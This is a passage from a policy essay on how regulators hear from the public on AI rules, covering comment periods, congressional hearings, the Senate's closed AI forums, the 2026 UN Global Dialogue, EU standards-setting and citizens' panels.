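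The pandemic makes this an imperfect test. It hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents hardest, and they may have had little time for zoning meetings in any format. Many people also didn't know about the online meetings. Still, travel and childcare can't have been the main obstacles if removing them made so little difference. Einstein and colleagues suspect interest and trust matter more, and suggest a shorter meeting might help more than an online one.

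Online meetings can attract more people than in-person ones. The Star Tribune's *Online meetings spark greater civic engagement* reports that more than 200 people logged in to one Minnesota county's virtual town halls on homeless shelters, while evening meetings before the pandemic seldom drew hundreds. But a large audience can be as unrepresentative as a small one.

As with written comments, an unrepresentative audience matters most when the missing people know something that those present don't. This is often true at housing meetings, where the people who would live in the new flats are mostly absent, since many of them don't live in the town yet. Hearings on AI accidents have a similar gap, because future victims don't know they will be harmed. Changing the venue won't bring them in, so the agency has to look for people who know their situation, such as doctors who treated patients after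 a medical AI system failed.

### What legislators hear from witnesses

Legislative committees avoid this problem by inviting their witnesses, but this lets the committee decide whom it hears. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 hearings in the US Congress from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. They tracked how the mix of witnesses varied between committees and over time, and found that some kinds of witness gave more analytical testimony than others.

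Partisan incentives are the most important influence on whether members of Congress choose to hear from scientists and other experts, according to Mclaren's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* *Hearings on the Hill*, a book by the three researchers whose work Mclaren summarizes, argues that close competition between the parties gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what legislators hear.

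These studies cover Congress in general rather than AI, and they measure who testified and what the witnesses said, so they can't show whether legislators learned anything. A member may have read the testimony in advance or left after one question. The findings do mean that the invitation list deserves as much scrutiny as the testimony. If a committee on AI safety calls four developers and one academic, that choice determines much of what it will hear.

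### The critique of public hearings and the reply

*Reframing Public Participation* (2004), by the planning scholars Judith Innes and David Booher, is the best-known general attack on public hearings. They argued that the methods American law usually requires, such as hearings and comment periods, don't convince people that they have been heard, seldom improve decisions and don't represent the public. The format also makes things worse, because speakers who get three minutes and no reply have good reason to exaggerate, and opponents harden their positions instead of looking for a solution. Innes and Booher preferred long-running groups in which officials and stakeholders learn together and negotiate, as some Californian groups had done over water.

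They drew mainly on case studies and their own experience, so their article is better evidence that hearings can fail in these ways than of how often they do. The alternative is also slow. The same participants may be involved in a regional water dispute for decades, which gives them time to build trust, but a regulator with nine months to write an AI rule probably doesn't have that time.

Hearings also have advantages over written comments. A committee member can interrupt a vague answer to ask for a number, and can see whether the witness knows it. Journalists are much more likely to report a chief executive's testimony than a passage deep in a company's written submission. Public answers also stay on the record under the witness's name.

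In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but he can't deny having done so. Any legislator can ask him why, because his 2023 view is on the public record, as it would not be if he had given it in a private conversation.

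These benefits depend on good questioning, but committees often question witnesses poorly. Members typically have about five minutes each, and some spend most of it on a speech. A rambling witness can also use up a member's time. One remedy is to let a member or a staff lawyer question a witness for half an hour on one subject. The British committee behind *Guardrails for growth* also took written evidence, so its members could question witnesses about what others had submitted.

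### The Senate's closed AI forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, said that ordinary hearings would not work for AI because opening statements, followed by five minutes per member on unrelated issues, would take too long to produce good policy. Instead, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, which were closed to the press and public.

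More than 60 senators came to the first meeting, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and reported that they all raised their hands. The answer was politically useful but gave almost no information about what that role should be. Ordinary senators couldn't question the guests directly, which removed the main advantage a meeting has over written submissions. Some senators complained about this and about the meeting being held behind closed doors.

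The later forums were smaller and more specialised, and one dealt with catastrophic risks. Participants also submitted written statements, and Schumer's office published many of them. This made the forums more open than their reputation suggests, although outsiders could not learn how guests had responded when challenged.

In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. More than a dozen civil society groups responded with a "shadow report". Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* notes that the forums had heard from people outside industry, but that the roadmap still put innovation, industry's priority, first. Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, campaigners and academics, asks how much weight the input from outside industry carried.

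The forums' format makes it hard to tell whether industry guests persuaded the senators to spend the money or the senators already wanted to spend it before the first forum. With a transcript, outsiders could at least see which arguments the senators pursued or ignored.

Closed meetings are still justified for some purposes. A developer won't publicly describe an unpatched weakness in its model, and a senator may admit confusion more readily without cameras. Neither reason requires closing all nine forums entirely. The senators could have held the general discussion in public and closed only the sensitive parts.

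### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Preparations for the UN's first Global Dialogue relied heavily on short speeches. On 18 March 2026 the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held an online consultation about what the July meeting should discuss and produce. Speaking slots were so scarce that people shared them. Davies, in *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, shared one with a university researcher.

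In *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Lara Castro (2026) spoke for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales. She asked for concrete outputs and for help in putting bans on dangerous uses of AI into practice. But in *CCIA Remarks on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Delsol (2026), speaking for the trade association CCIA, asked for summaries by the chairs and opposed any negotiated text or prescriptive recommendations.

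Both statements are clear, but they would have been equally clear in an email. The co-chairs learned from them that two groups disagreed about the purpose of the Dialogue. Neither speaker said whether a compromise, such as a list of non-binding recommendations, would be acceptable, so someone would have had to ask.

The following month, 32 organisations sent the co-chairs suggestions on the format. Their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked for sessions in which participants could respond to one another in real time, with at least half the time for speakers from outside government. It also asked for background documents and guiding questions at least seven working days ahead, and for published reports showing where participants agreed and disagreed and what had happened to their suggestions.

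UNESCO held an invitation-only consultation in Paris the day after the letter. According to IRCAI (2026), an AI research centre that took part, participants wanted the July meeting to bring out disagreements as well as agreements. IRCAI's account lists about a dozen shared priorities, including open models and gender equality, but no disagreements.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. By then the organisers had received about 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* (opening ceremony). Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The written consultation was probably much more inclusive than the meeting. The first day's timetable, published by the United Nations, gave governments two hours in plenary and other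 stakeholders one. An hour is enough for 20 speakers at three minutes each, but more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some could also speak in the smaller thematic sessions.

The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, records the session on AI safety, which took place on the second morning and lasted almost three hours. The five panellists had 25 minutes in total, with three minutes each for a first answer and one for closing remarks. The moderator stopped a member of the UN's scientific panel as she reached the part of her question about who suffers most from fragmented rules, and later apologised to the panellists for cutting everyone off. Governments and other stakeholders then spoke in turn at a lectern with a visible timer and a microphone that switched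 off automatically. The speaker from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, lost sound as he began to explain the organisation's work on AI.

Drafters could still have learned from the session. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said his firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different AI rules, but failed because the same term can have different meanings in different rules. One international standard, he said, uses "transparency" to mean explaining a model, while the EU AI Act uses it to mean keeping logs and other evidence. Latvia's delegate reported that developers of a European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a disinformation network and had no channel for warning other developers.

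These facts are useful, and they raise obvious questions about which log requirements caused the trouble and what a warning would need to contain. Ahmed also disagreed with the idea that companies should build governance into an AI application from the start. He said that rules change too fast and that firms should keep the two separate. He made this point in his closing minute, and the panel ended before anyone could reply.

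The main product of the Dialogue was a summary by the co-chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it identifies four areas of "emerging convergence": AI offers great benefits if countries weigh the risks; persistent divides in computing power and skills need investment; human rights, and children especially, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few would object to these statements because they are too general to draft a rule from. The earlier written submissions were more revealing because, as IT-Online reports, they showed that different groups had different priorities.

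Five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start but found little direct exchange between governments and others. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked that attendees who never got to speak be given another way to contribute. Aneja and Gupta made the more basic criticism that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and noted that the United States was absent.

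The Dialogue had no rule to draft, and it put the scientific panel's first report in front of more than 60 ministers, so it would be unfair to judge it only by how much information it gave drafters. Its size is uncertain. The usual figure of 4,200 participants is the number who registered, according to the closing speeches in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE gives more than 3,000, and the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200.

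One co-chair said at the close that she hoped for more time to listen to all the speakers. Another hour would add only 20 short speeches, so the new co-chairs, whom the United Nations announced in October, would gain more by changing the format before the next Dialogue on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Written comments first, then a hearing on disputed points

A meeting before the comment deadline, like NIST's workshop on AI and cybersecurity, helps people understand a draft. After the deadline, officials know where the written comments contradict one another and can spend a whole meeting on those points.

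Most of the 400 comments on the imaginary agency's 72-hour deadline for incident reports express preferences that more discussion won't change. But if companies say that reports made within three days are usually wrong, and campaigners say they are usually right, that factual dispute could change the rule. The agency could invite two companies' incident managers, an aviation safety official with experience of early reports and two independent researchers, and question them for three hours on this alone. Each witness would get more than half an hour on average, instead of three minutes.

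The experts could also appear together. Australian courts developed a procedure, sometimes called "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, then give evidence side by side. The judge lets them question each other. In a dispute about whether a test can detect dangerous capabilities in an AI model, this would quickly show whether the experts disagreed because they had different data or because they applied different standards to the same data. The agency would still have to choose the experts carefully, since two people from similar backgrounds may make the same mistake.

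Publishing the questions in advance lets witnesses bring the relevant records and consult colleagues. The seven working days that the 32 organisations requested would be enough to answer many questions but not to do new research. Witnesses may, however, arrive with a polished speech on each question. Officials can avoid this by taking prepared answers in writing and using the meeting only for follow-up questions.

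Organizers can also give participants a case to work through. PNAI (2026), the AI policy network of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, suggested "stress-testing" exercises and simulations for the Dialogue, including one about a cross-border incident. For a reporting rule, officials could describe a fictional accident and ask a developer, a hospital and a regulator to fill in the draft form. If the three give different dates for when the incident began, the drafters have found a flaw they might have missed in months of general statements. These exercises are promising, but PNAI offers no evidence comparing them with ordinary hearings.

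### Reply comment periods

Stakeholders can also challenge one another without meeting. An agency can publish the comments it has received and then open a shorter reply comment period, in which people can answer them. A few American laws require something similar. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the environmental regulator must let people present their views orally on certain rules and then keep the record open for 30 days for rebuttals.

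Most agencies seldom offer reply comment periods. Balla searched the *Federal Register* from January 2008 to January 2011 and found only 70 documents with them, including a few duplicates. The documents came from ten agencies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued more than half. The reply period typically ended one or two weeks after the comment deadline, and the longest ended 45 days after. In one case, the Copyright Office set the same deadline for comments and replies, which left no time to answer comments filed on the last day.

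FCC officials told Balla that reply periods also improve the first round of comments. A company that expects its rivals to check its claims is less likely to ask for everything it can think of, and more likely to separate what it needs from what it would like. The officials said the replies are often more useful than the original comments, because by then the dispute has narrowed to the essential points.

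Balla followed one FCC rulemaking on the fees the agency charges the companies it regulates. It drew nine comments and five replies. The telecommunications company Global Crossing asked for a cap on total fees for operators of undersea cables. In the reply period, which closed a week after the comment deadline, Verizon and Qwest argued against the cap by comparing the fees for undersea cables with those for land and satellite systems. The FCC sided with them. It might have done so without their replies, but it had seen the best objections to Global Crossing's proposal before deciding. Other replies were less valuable, including one that simply agreed with an earlier comment that the fees fell too heavily on small broadcasters.

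The evidence is thin, since it consists of one small case and the impressions of officials who had chosen to use the procedure. Balla couldn't say how much time reply periods add overall. The Department of Transportation encouraged them in an internal memo, but officials hardly used them more, partly because they were under pressure to finish rules quickly. Some of Balla's interviewees thought reply periods pointless when stakeholders mostly agree or when the choice is all or nothing. Balla therefore recommended that agencies use them where appropriate, but didn't propose requiring them.

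Reply comment periods seem well suited to AI safety rules because developers hold so much of the evidence. If a developer wrote that independent testing would delay every release by four months, testing firms could respond by reporting how long their last ten evaluations took. That correction is worth the extra two weeks, and officials can sort the first comments in the meantime.

Commenters can reply to one another only if the agency publishes the comments promptly. The Department of Transportation published them in a median of three days in Balla's sample, but nobody can answer comments that arrive on the last day unless there is a separate reply period. The EU's AI Office kept the survey responses on its code confidential, so participants couldn't have corrected one another's claims however long they had.

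## Who responds and who gets private access

A reply period lets commenters correct one another, but it leaves two separate problems. One is self-selection, which means that the people who answer an open call differ from the people the rule would affect. A reply period can't supply the views of people who never comment. The other is unequal access, which means that officials hear some stakeholders privately, and often earlier, while everyone else has to use the comment form. Commenters can't answer an argument that a company makes to officials in private.

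A longer comment period only partly reduces self-selection. It helps people who need more time to respond, but doesn't reach those who never heard about the draft. It also doesn't make private access more equal, because much of the private contact happens before the comment period opens, while officials are still writing the draft.

### Business predominance among commenters

Most of the evidence on who comments comes from American rulemaking in general. In a 1998 study of eleven regulations, the political scientist Marissa Golden found that businesses and their associations sent at least two-thirds of the comments on each of the eight environmental and road safety rules. The other three, on housing, drew a more mixed group. Golden didn't find that business had undue influence on the final texts. When commenters disagreed, agencies tended to side with those who supported the proposal.

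*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) reached a different conclusion about influence, using a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. Business sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. These rules had attracted little public attention. A law on licensing AI models would probably draw a wider range of commenters, but a template for incident reports might not.

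In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues analysed over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and had more success in changing the rules. A rich bank may succeed because it can afford better lawyers or because it knows how a trading desk works. An agency should accept good corrections from anyone, but it should worry if others with equally good ones can't afford to write them up.

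Meetings show a similar pattern. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 American rules that went through White House review, during which outsiders can ask to meet the reviewers. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Groups may lobby mostly on rules they expect to be able to change, so the association could overstate their influence, but the right to request a meeting didn't put everyone on an equal footing.

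### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner explains how businesses can gain influence even when officials are neither corrupt nor lazy. In her account, American law lets people send an agency as much material as they like, and the agency has to consider all of it. If officials overlook a serious point, a court may strike down the rule. Companies therefore have good reason to raise every technical and legal objection they can think of, and officials to answer those objections in advance.

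The proposal gets longer and more technical as a result. Groups with one or two staff can't follow it and drop out, so nobody is left to tell officials that many of the objections are padding. The people who can write in the draft's technical and legal terms then decide what the argument is about. Wagner calls this information capture, and thinks it can happen even if no company is trying to manipulate the agency.

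Sally Katzen, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told Federal News Network that comments grew longer as notices did, and that those the rules were meant to help no longer had the resources to respond.

Wagner later collected data with two colleagues, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) covers the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries:

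| Per rule or across all rules | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Share of comments | about 81% | 4% |

Changes made after the comment period favoured industry over the public interest by four to one. This ratio is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because correcting any mistakes in the EPA's proposals about how factories work would usually count as a change in industry's favour. The early contacts are more worrying, because a company that helped shape the proposal has less to ask for in its comments, and comparing the draft with the final text won't reveal its influence.

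Wagner quotes a corporate official, interviewed by another researcher, who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation. The company gave the draft to the EPA before the agency had really started on its own, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact". Anyone who commented on the eventual proposal would have been responding partly to the company's draft, even if the comment period had been twice as long.

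### What only AI developers know

Officials usually have a good reason to talk to companies early. An EPA official in the same set of interviews said the alternative was "writing rules that are ridiculous because we don't fully understand" the industry. This argument is strong when only the companies have the facts.

How much AI developers know that other respondents don't depends on the question. Only the developer knows what an unreleased model did in internal tests, how its staff noticed the last serious incident, or how many weeks a round of testing added to a release. Once a model is public, outside researchers can test it too, and if its weights are available, they can do most of what the developer can. When a diagnostic system fails, the hospital knows more than the developer about what happened on the ward. Developers have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept.

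An agency can sort its questions this way before it invites anyone. It can then ask developers for figures and records on matters only they know about, and put the remaining questions to everyone at the same time. Developers will still choose what to hand over. A company will more readily mention that testing delayed a release by four months than that the testing found a dangerous fault. Officials should therefore ask, for example, for all of a company's test delays over the past year instead of letting it pick one.

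### The sustainability omnibus roundtable

The EU's sustainability omnibus, a separate law from the AI omnibus, reduced companies' duties to check for and report on harm to people and the environment. The European Ombudsman criticised the haste with which it was prepared, and its preparation is also a clear example of unequal access.

On 6 February 2025, 20 days before it presented the proposal, the European Commission held a closed roundtable in place of a public consultation. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, analysed the list of 110 participating organisations. At least two-thirds represented business, and 13 were non-governmental organisations. The participants made up less than 1% of the organisations on the EU's lobbying register but accounted for more than a tenth of the lobby meetings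 the Commission had published since December 2024, so officials were mostly hearing again from organisations they already knew well.

The Commission didn't publish the roundtable's agenda, participants or minutes. Its senior officials normally have to disclose meetings with lobbyists, but not when the Commission itself asks for facts or expertise. Transparency International EU got the list of participants 17 months after the roundtable, when the law had been in place for about five months. By then, a trade union or small manufacturer that had been left out could hardly have used the list to ask for a second meeting.

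A business majority proves little here, since the proposal was about duties on business. The figures for small companies are more damaging because helping them was a main justification for the omnibus. They and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of the published meetings of the responsible commissioner, his staff and the European Parliament's lead negotiator. The report also notes that ExxonMobil, which met the commissioner the day before the roundtable, later claimed that one of the laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success, so its claim isn't proof of influence.

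According to Kergueno and colleagues, the Commission's new approach to better regulation sets no rules on balance or transparency for closed meetings of this kind, which the Commission calls "reality checks" and could next hold on AI.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards

Much of the detail behind the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will be in technical standards. The Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to do so. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Committee members therefore have far more influence than people who can only comment.

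The committee's membership isn't public. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. A multinational can join through the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries made nearly the same point and turned out to have the same line manager.

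The European Commission cited a different count in its reply to the Ombudsman, who took up the group's complaint. In a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry experts were still the majority.

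The two counts may be compatible. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn are probably more likely to work in business, while people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. A consultant might also have described himself as independent. But the questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the Commission said it had no official statistics, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate.

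In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* raised the unresolved legal question of whether the public must have access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law, but it didn't rule on these records. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

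The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the committee's work, reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is trying to involve more civil society organisations. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

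The Commission's review can catch a standard that contradicts the AI Act. It helps less when the Act leaves a choice open, such as how much bias a recruitment system may have, because the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Anyone can comment on a draft standard during a "public enquiry", but by then the committee has made most of its choices. Publishing the experts' employers would at least show who made those choices.

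### Civil society at the AI summits

Since 2023, governments have held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the summits gradually opened to outside participants. Few civil society groups attended Bletchley. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but restricted access to the main summit. In New Delhi, in February 2026, the Indian government put civil society sessions on the official programme and let in the general public.

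Civil society participants still weren't allowed in on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Hickok and colleagues write that organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak, but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

Some groups organised their own two-day programme alongside the New Delhi summit. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that it had more than 21 sessions, with about 500 participants and 120 speakers at the larger of its two meetings. The ratio of speakers to listeners was much higher than at the UN's Global Dialogue, but participants had no direct way to put their conclusions into the summit's declaration.

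Hickok and colleagues work for the organisations that ran this event, so they have an interest in more access. The declaration was also voluntary, so being left out of the drafting mattered less than it would have for a binding rule. Groups that missed out on a speech lost only prestige. Hickok and colleagues' most useful proposal for the 2027 summit in Geneva is a standard process for receiving and summarising outside contributions, which would let groups prepare. At present each host sets up a new process, and groups often learn late how they can take part.

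### Remedies, from cheap to expensive

Publishing meeting records is the easiest remedy, since an official needs only a few minutes to list who came, whom they represented, what they discussed and which papers they left. The list should appear while the comment period is open, so that others can respond, and it should include meetings the agency itself called. But publishing records doesn't balance access on its own. Non-governmental organisations still accounted for fewer than one in ten of the published meetings that Kergueno and colleagues counted for the commissioner, his staff and the lead negotiator.

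Translation has also become cheap, although somebody who knows the subject must check the terms. It removes a barrier for people who don't read English, but they may find the draft just as hard to follow in their own language. A four-page summary in plain words would probably help more people. Either measure will probably have only a modest effect, since putting American comment procedures online made commenting much easier but brought in few ordinary citizens.

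In direct outreach, officials contact affected groups themselves instead of waiting for them to find the notice. For a rule on AI incidents, they could telephone ten hospitals, five insurers and five patient groups. With an hour for each call and another for notes, this would take one official a working week. There are no good trials of outreach in AI rulemaking, but it is the only remedy here that reaches people who don't know about the draft. Officials should publish the notes, or the calls will become another form of private access.

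Balance rules limit the share of seats that one interest can hold. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules for JTC 21 like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their engineers. This is a good objection to copying the conflict rule, but not to publishing affiliations or limiting how many people one employer can send. The limit would have to count people by employer instead of by country, and consultants would have to name their clients. Reserving seats also doesn't help if nobody can afford to fill them.

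Paying groups to participate addresses that problem but costs more. The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work of all kinds, including AI. By comparison, five large technology companies spent over €35 million on influencing EU rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by the campaign group SOMO.

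The grants do seem to increase participation, but nobody has measured whether they change the standards. By the Commission's account, the consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the small-business organisation leads the group working on risk management. The environmental body mostly monitors the AI work. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which ANEC trained with money from a foundation. Groups that depend on the Commission for money may hesitate to criticise it, so a mix of funders is preferable.

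Protected channels for safety data too dangerous to publish are probably the hardest to run. The agency needs secure storage, staff who can judge the material, and a rule about what counts as confidential, because companies tend to mark everything confidential. It could reject any confidential filing that doesn't include a public summary.

In American anti-dumping cases, the lawyers for one side can see the other side's confidential business data under an order that forbids them to share it, even with their own clients. An AI regulator could let a few independent researchers check the confidential parts of submissions on similar terms. It should also accept confidential filings from outside testers and company employees, who may have results that a developer left out.

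## Panels of randomly chosen citizens

When officials telephone hospitals and patient groups, they reach people who would never have found the draft, but they still choose whom to call. Members of a citizens' panel are instead chosen mostly by lottery. They then spend days learning about and discussing a question, which few commenters can do. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such panels worldwide. Many are called citizens' assemblies.

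### How a panel works

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes each step.

The organisers posted invitations to 16,200 people picked at random from a database of three million residents. Half went to people in less favourable circumstances, who tend to be less willing to join a panel. 1,170 people (7.2%) accepted. The organisers then used stratified random selection to choose 60 of them, so that the group roughly matched the population by region, language, age, sex and social background, with extra places for young people.

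Members received €320 for six days, plus lunch, childcare and, if they lived far away, a hotel room. All 60 attended the first weekend, and only three dropped out later. The fees totalled less than €20,000, but the venue, facilitators and hotel rooms probably cost much more.

Experts then brief the members. Ideally the experts disagree with one another, so that members hear the best case for each side and can question both. In Brussels, members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, wrote down questions and heard experts answer them the next day. On the second weekend they worked in small groups, with facilitators to help everyone take part. On the third, experts criticised the draft and members voted on nine messages. One was that AI should help workers without replacing them, and another was that humans should keep the final responsibility in medicine and war. Officials, companies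 and civil society groups responded at a ceremony on 25 May.

### Deliberative polls and Polis

The members of a citizens' panel write recommendations together. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what each participant thinks before and after deliberating. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. A control group answers without joining the discussions, which helps researchers separate the effect of the discussions from that of the week's news. Participants don't have to agree on a text, so they are under less pressure to compromise, but they can only choose among answers that the organisers wrote.

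In October 2025, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on the proposals in a Colorado law about automated decisions. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado, with a control group of 67. The Colorado groups were so small that, on a yes-or-no question, the gap between them would have to reach about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test.

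A month later the laboratory held a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as a person approving an action before the agent completes it. Someone drafting a rule can use this finding because it identifies a condition that changes people's minds.

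Polis, an online tool, handles much larger groups. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who voted similarly, then looks for statements that all the groups support, roughly by multiplying the shares of each group that agree. A statement backed by 90% of one group and 20% of another scores 0.18, while one backed by 60% of both scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group is ten times as large.

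Polis users vote without having to argue with each other, which keeps the exercise civil but loses the reasons behind the votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main limit of Polis. Polis also doesn't choose its participants by lot, so if the organisers simply publish a link, participants select themselves, as in an open comment period.

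### Does a lottery mirror the public?

The argument for listening to a citizens' panel depends on two premises: that selection by lot produces a group that mirrors the public, and that information and discussion improve the group's judgement. If both are true, the panel's conclusions show roughly what the public would think if everyone had time to study the question, and officials should give them weight.

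A panel is no longer a purely random sample once people decline the invitation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, for a Swiss assembly in November 2025, organisers from two universities wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Only 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers picked 40 by a weighted draw.

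| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Stanford forum on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February to April 2024 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Participants | 60 | 40 | 503 |
| Format | Three weekends in person | Two weekends in person | Online discussions |
| Result | Nine messages | 20 proposals | Measured opinions |
| Response | Speeches at a ceremony | Organisers promised to publicise the proposals | Statements from company executives |

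Of the Swiss people who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a degree and 11% were on the political right. Among those willing to attend, the shares were 49% and 7%. The weighted draw lowered the share of graduates to 37.5% and raised the share of people on the right to 8%. In a group this small, the remaining political gap is about one person.

These distortions are modest, but the organisers were comparing volunteers with the tenth of people who had answered at all. They suspect that the technical subject put off some who didn't feel familiar with AI. Selecting people by age and education can't correct for interest in AI, because no census records it. Belgium had a similar gap at the other end of the education scale, where people who had not finished upper secondary school made up 17% of the panel instead of the 22% they should have.

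Small panels also measure public opinion imprecisely. If the public were evenly split on a question, a perfectly random group of 60 would still divide 33 to 27, or more unevenly, about half the time. Readers can therefore infer something about public opinion from a near-unanimous vote, but almost nothing from a narrow one.

Panels should still be compared with other ways of hearing from the public. A panel with a 7% acceptance rate represents the public poorly, but much better than NTIA's consultation on open models, which drew about one comment per million Americans, mostly from people with a stake in the answer.

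### Does deliberation improve judgement?

Members of both panels came to like AI more. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers took this to confirm that panels transform people. But there was no control group, and a change of opinion is an improvement only if the new opinion is better founded. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the panel's report, which warns of unemployment and lost pay.

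There is better evidence that preparation improves the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first thought through their views with a chatbot that was instructed not to steer them. Their groups later justified their arguments better and showed more respect for counterarguments. The effect was modest. An average discussion after this preparation would score higher than about 62% of discussions without it. The score measures how people argue, though, and a courteous group can still reach a bad conclusion from a one-sided briefing.

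Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of power over the panel. Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel, and in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) they argue that its framing led members towards existing EU policy, which the large technology companies had already shaped. Their term "citizenwashing" means using a panel to make a settled policy look popular.

The Belgian panel was more critical than this suggests. Its members criticised the power of a few large companies and raised the idea of a tax on robots. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, admits that some distance remained between the members' concerns and the AI Act. But Petit and Oleart are right about the power of framing. The organisers deliberately left out how AI works, because they considered citizens' expertise "social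 and human, not technological", and opened with demonstrations of useful applications. Given that framing, it is unsurprising that none of the nine messages is about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

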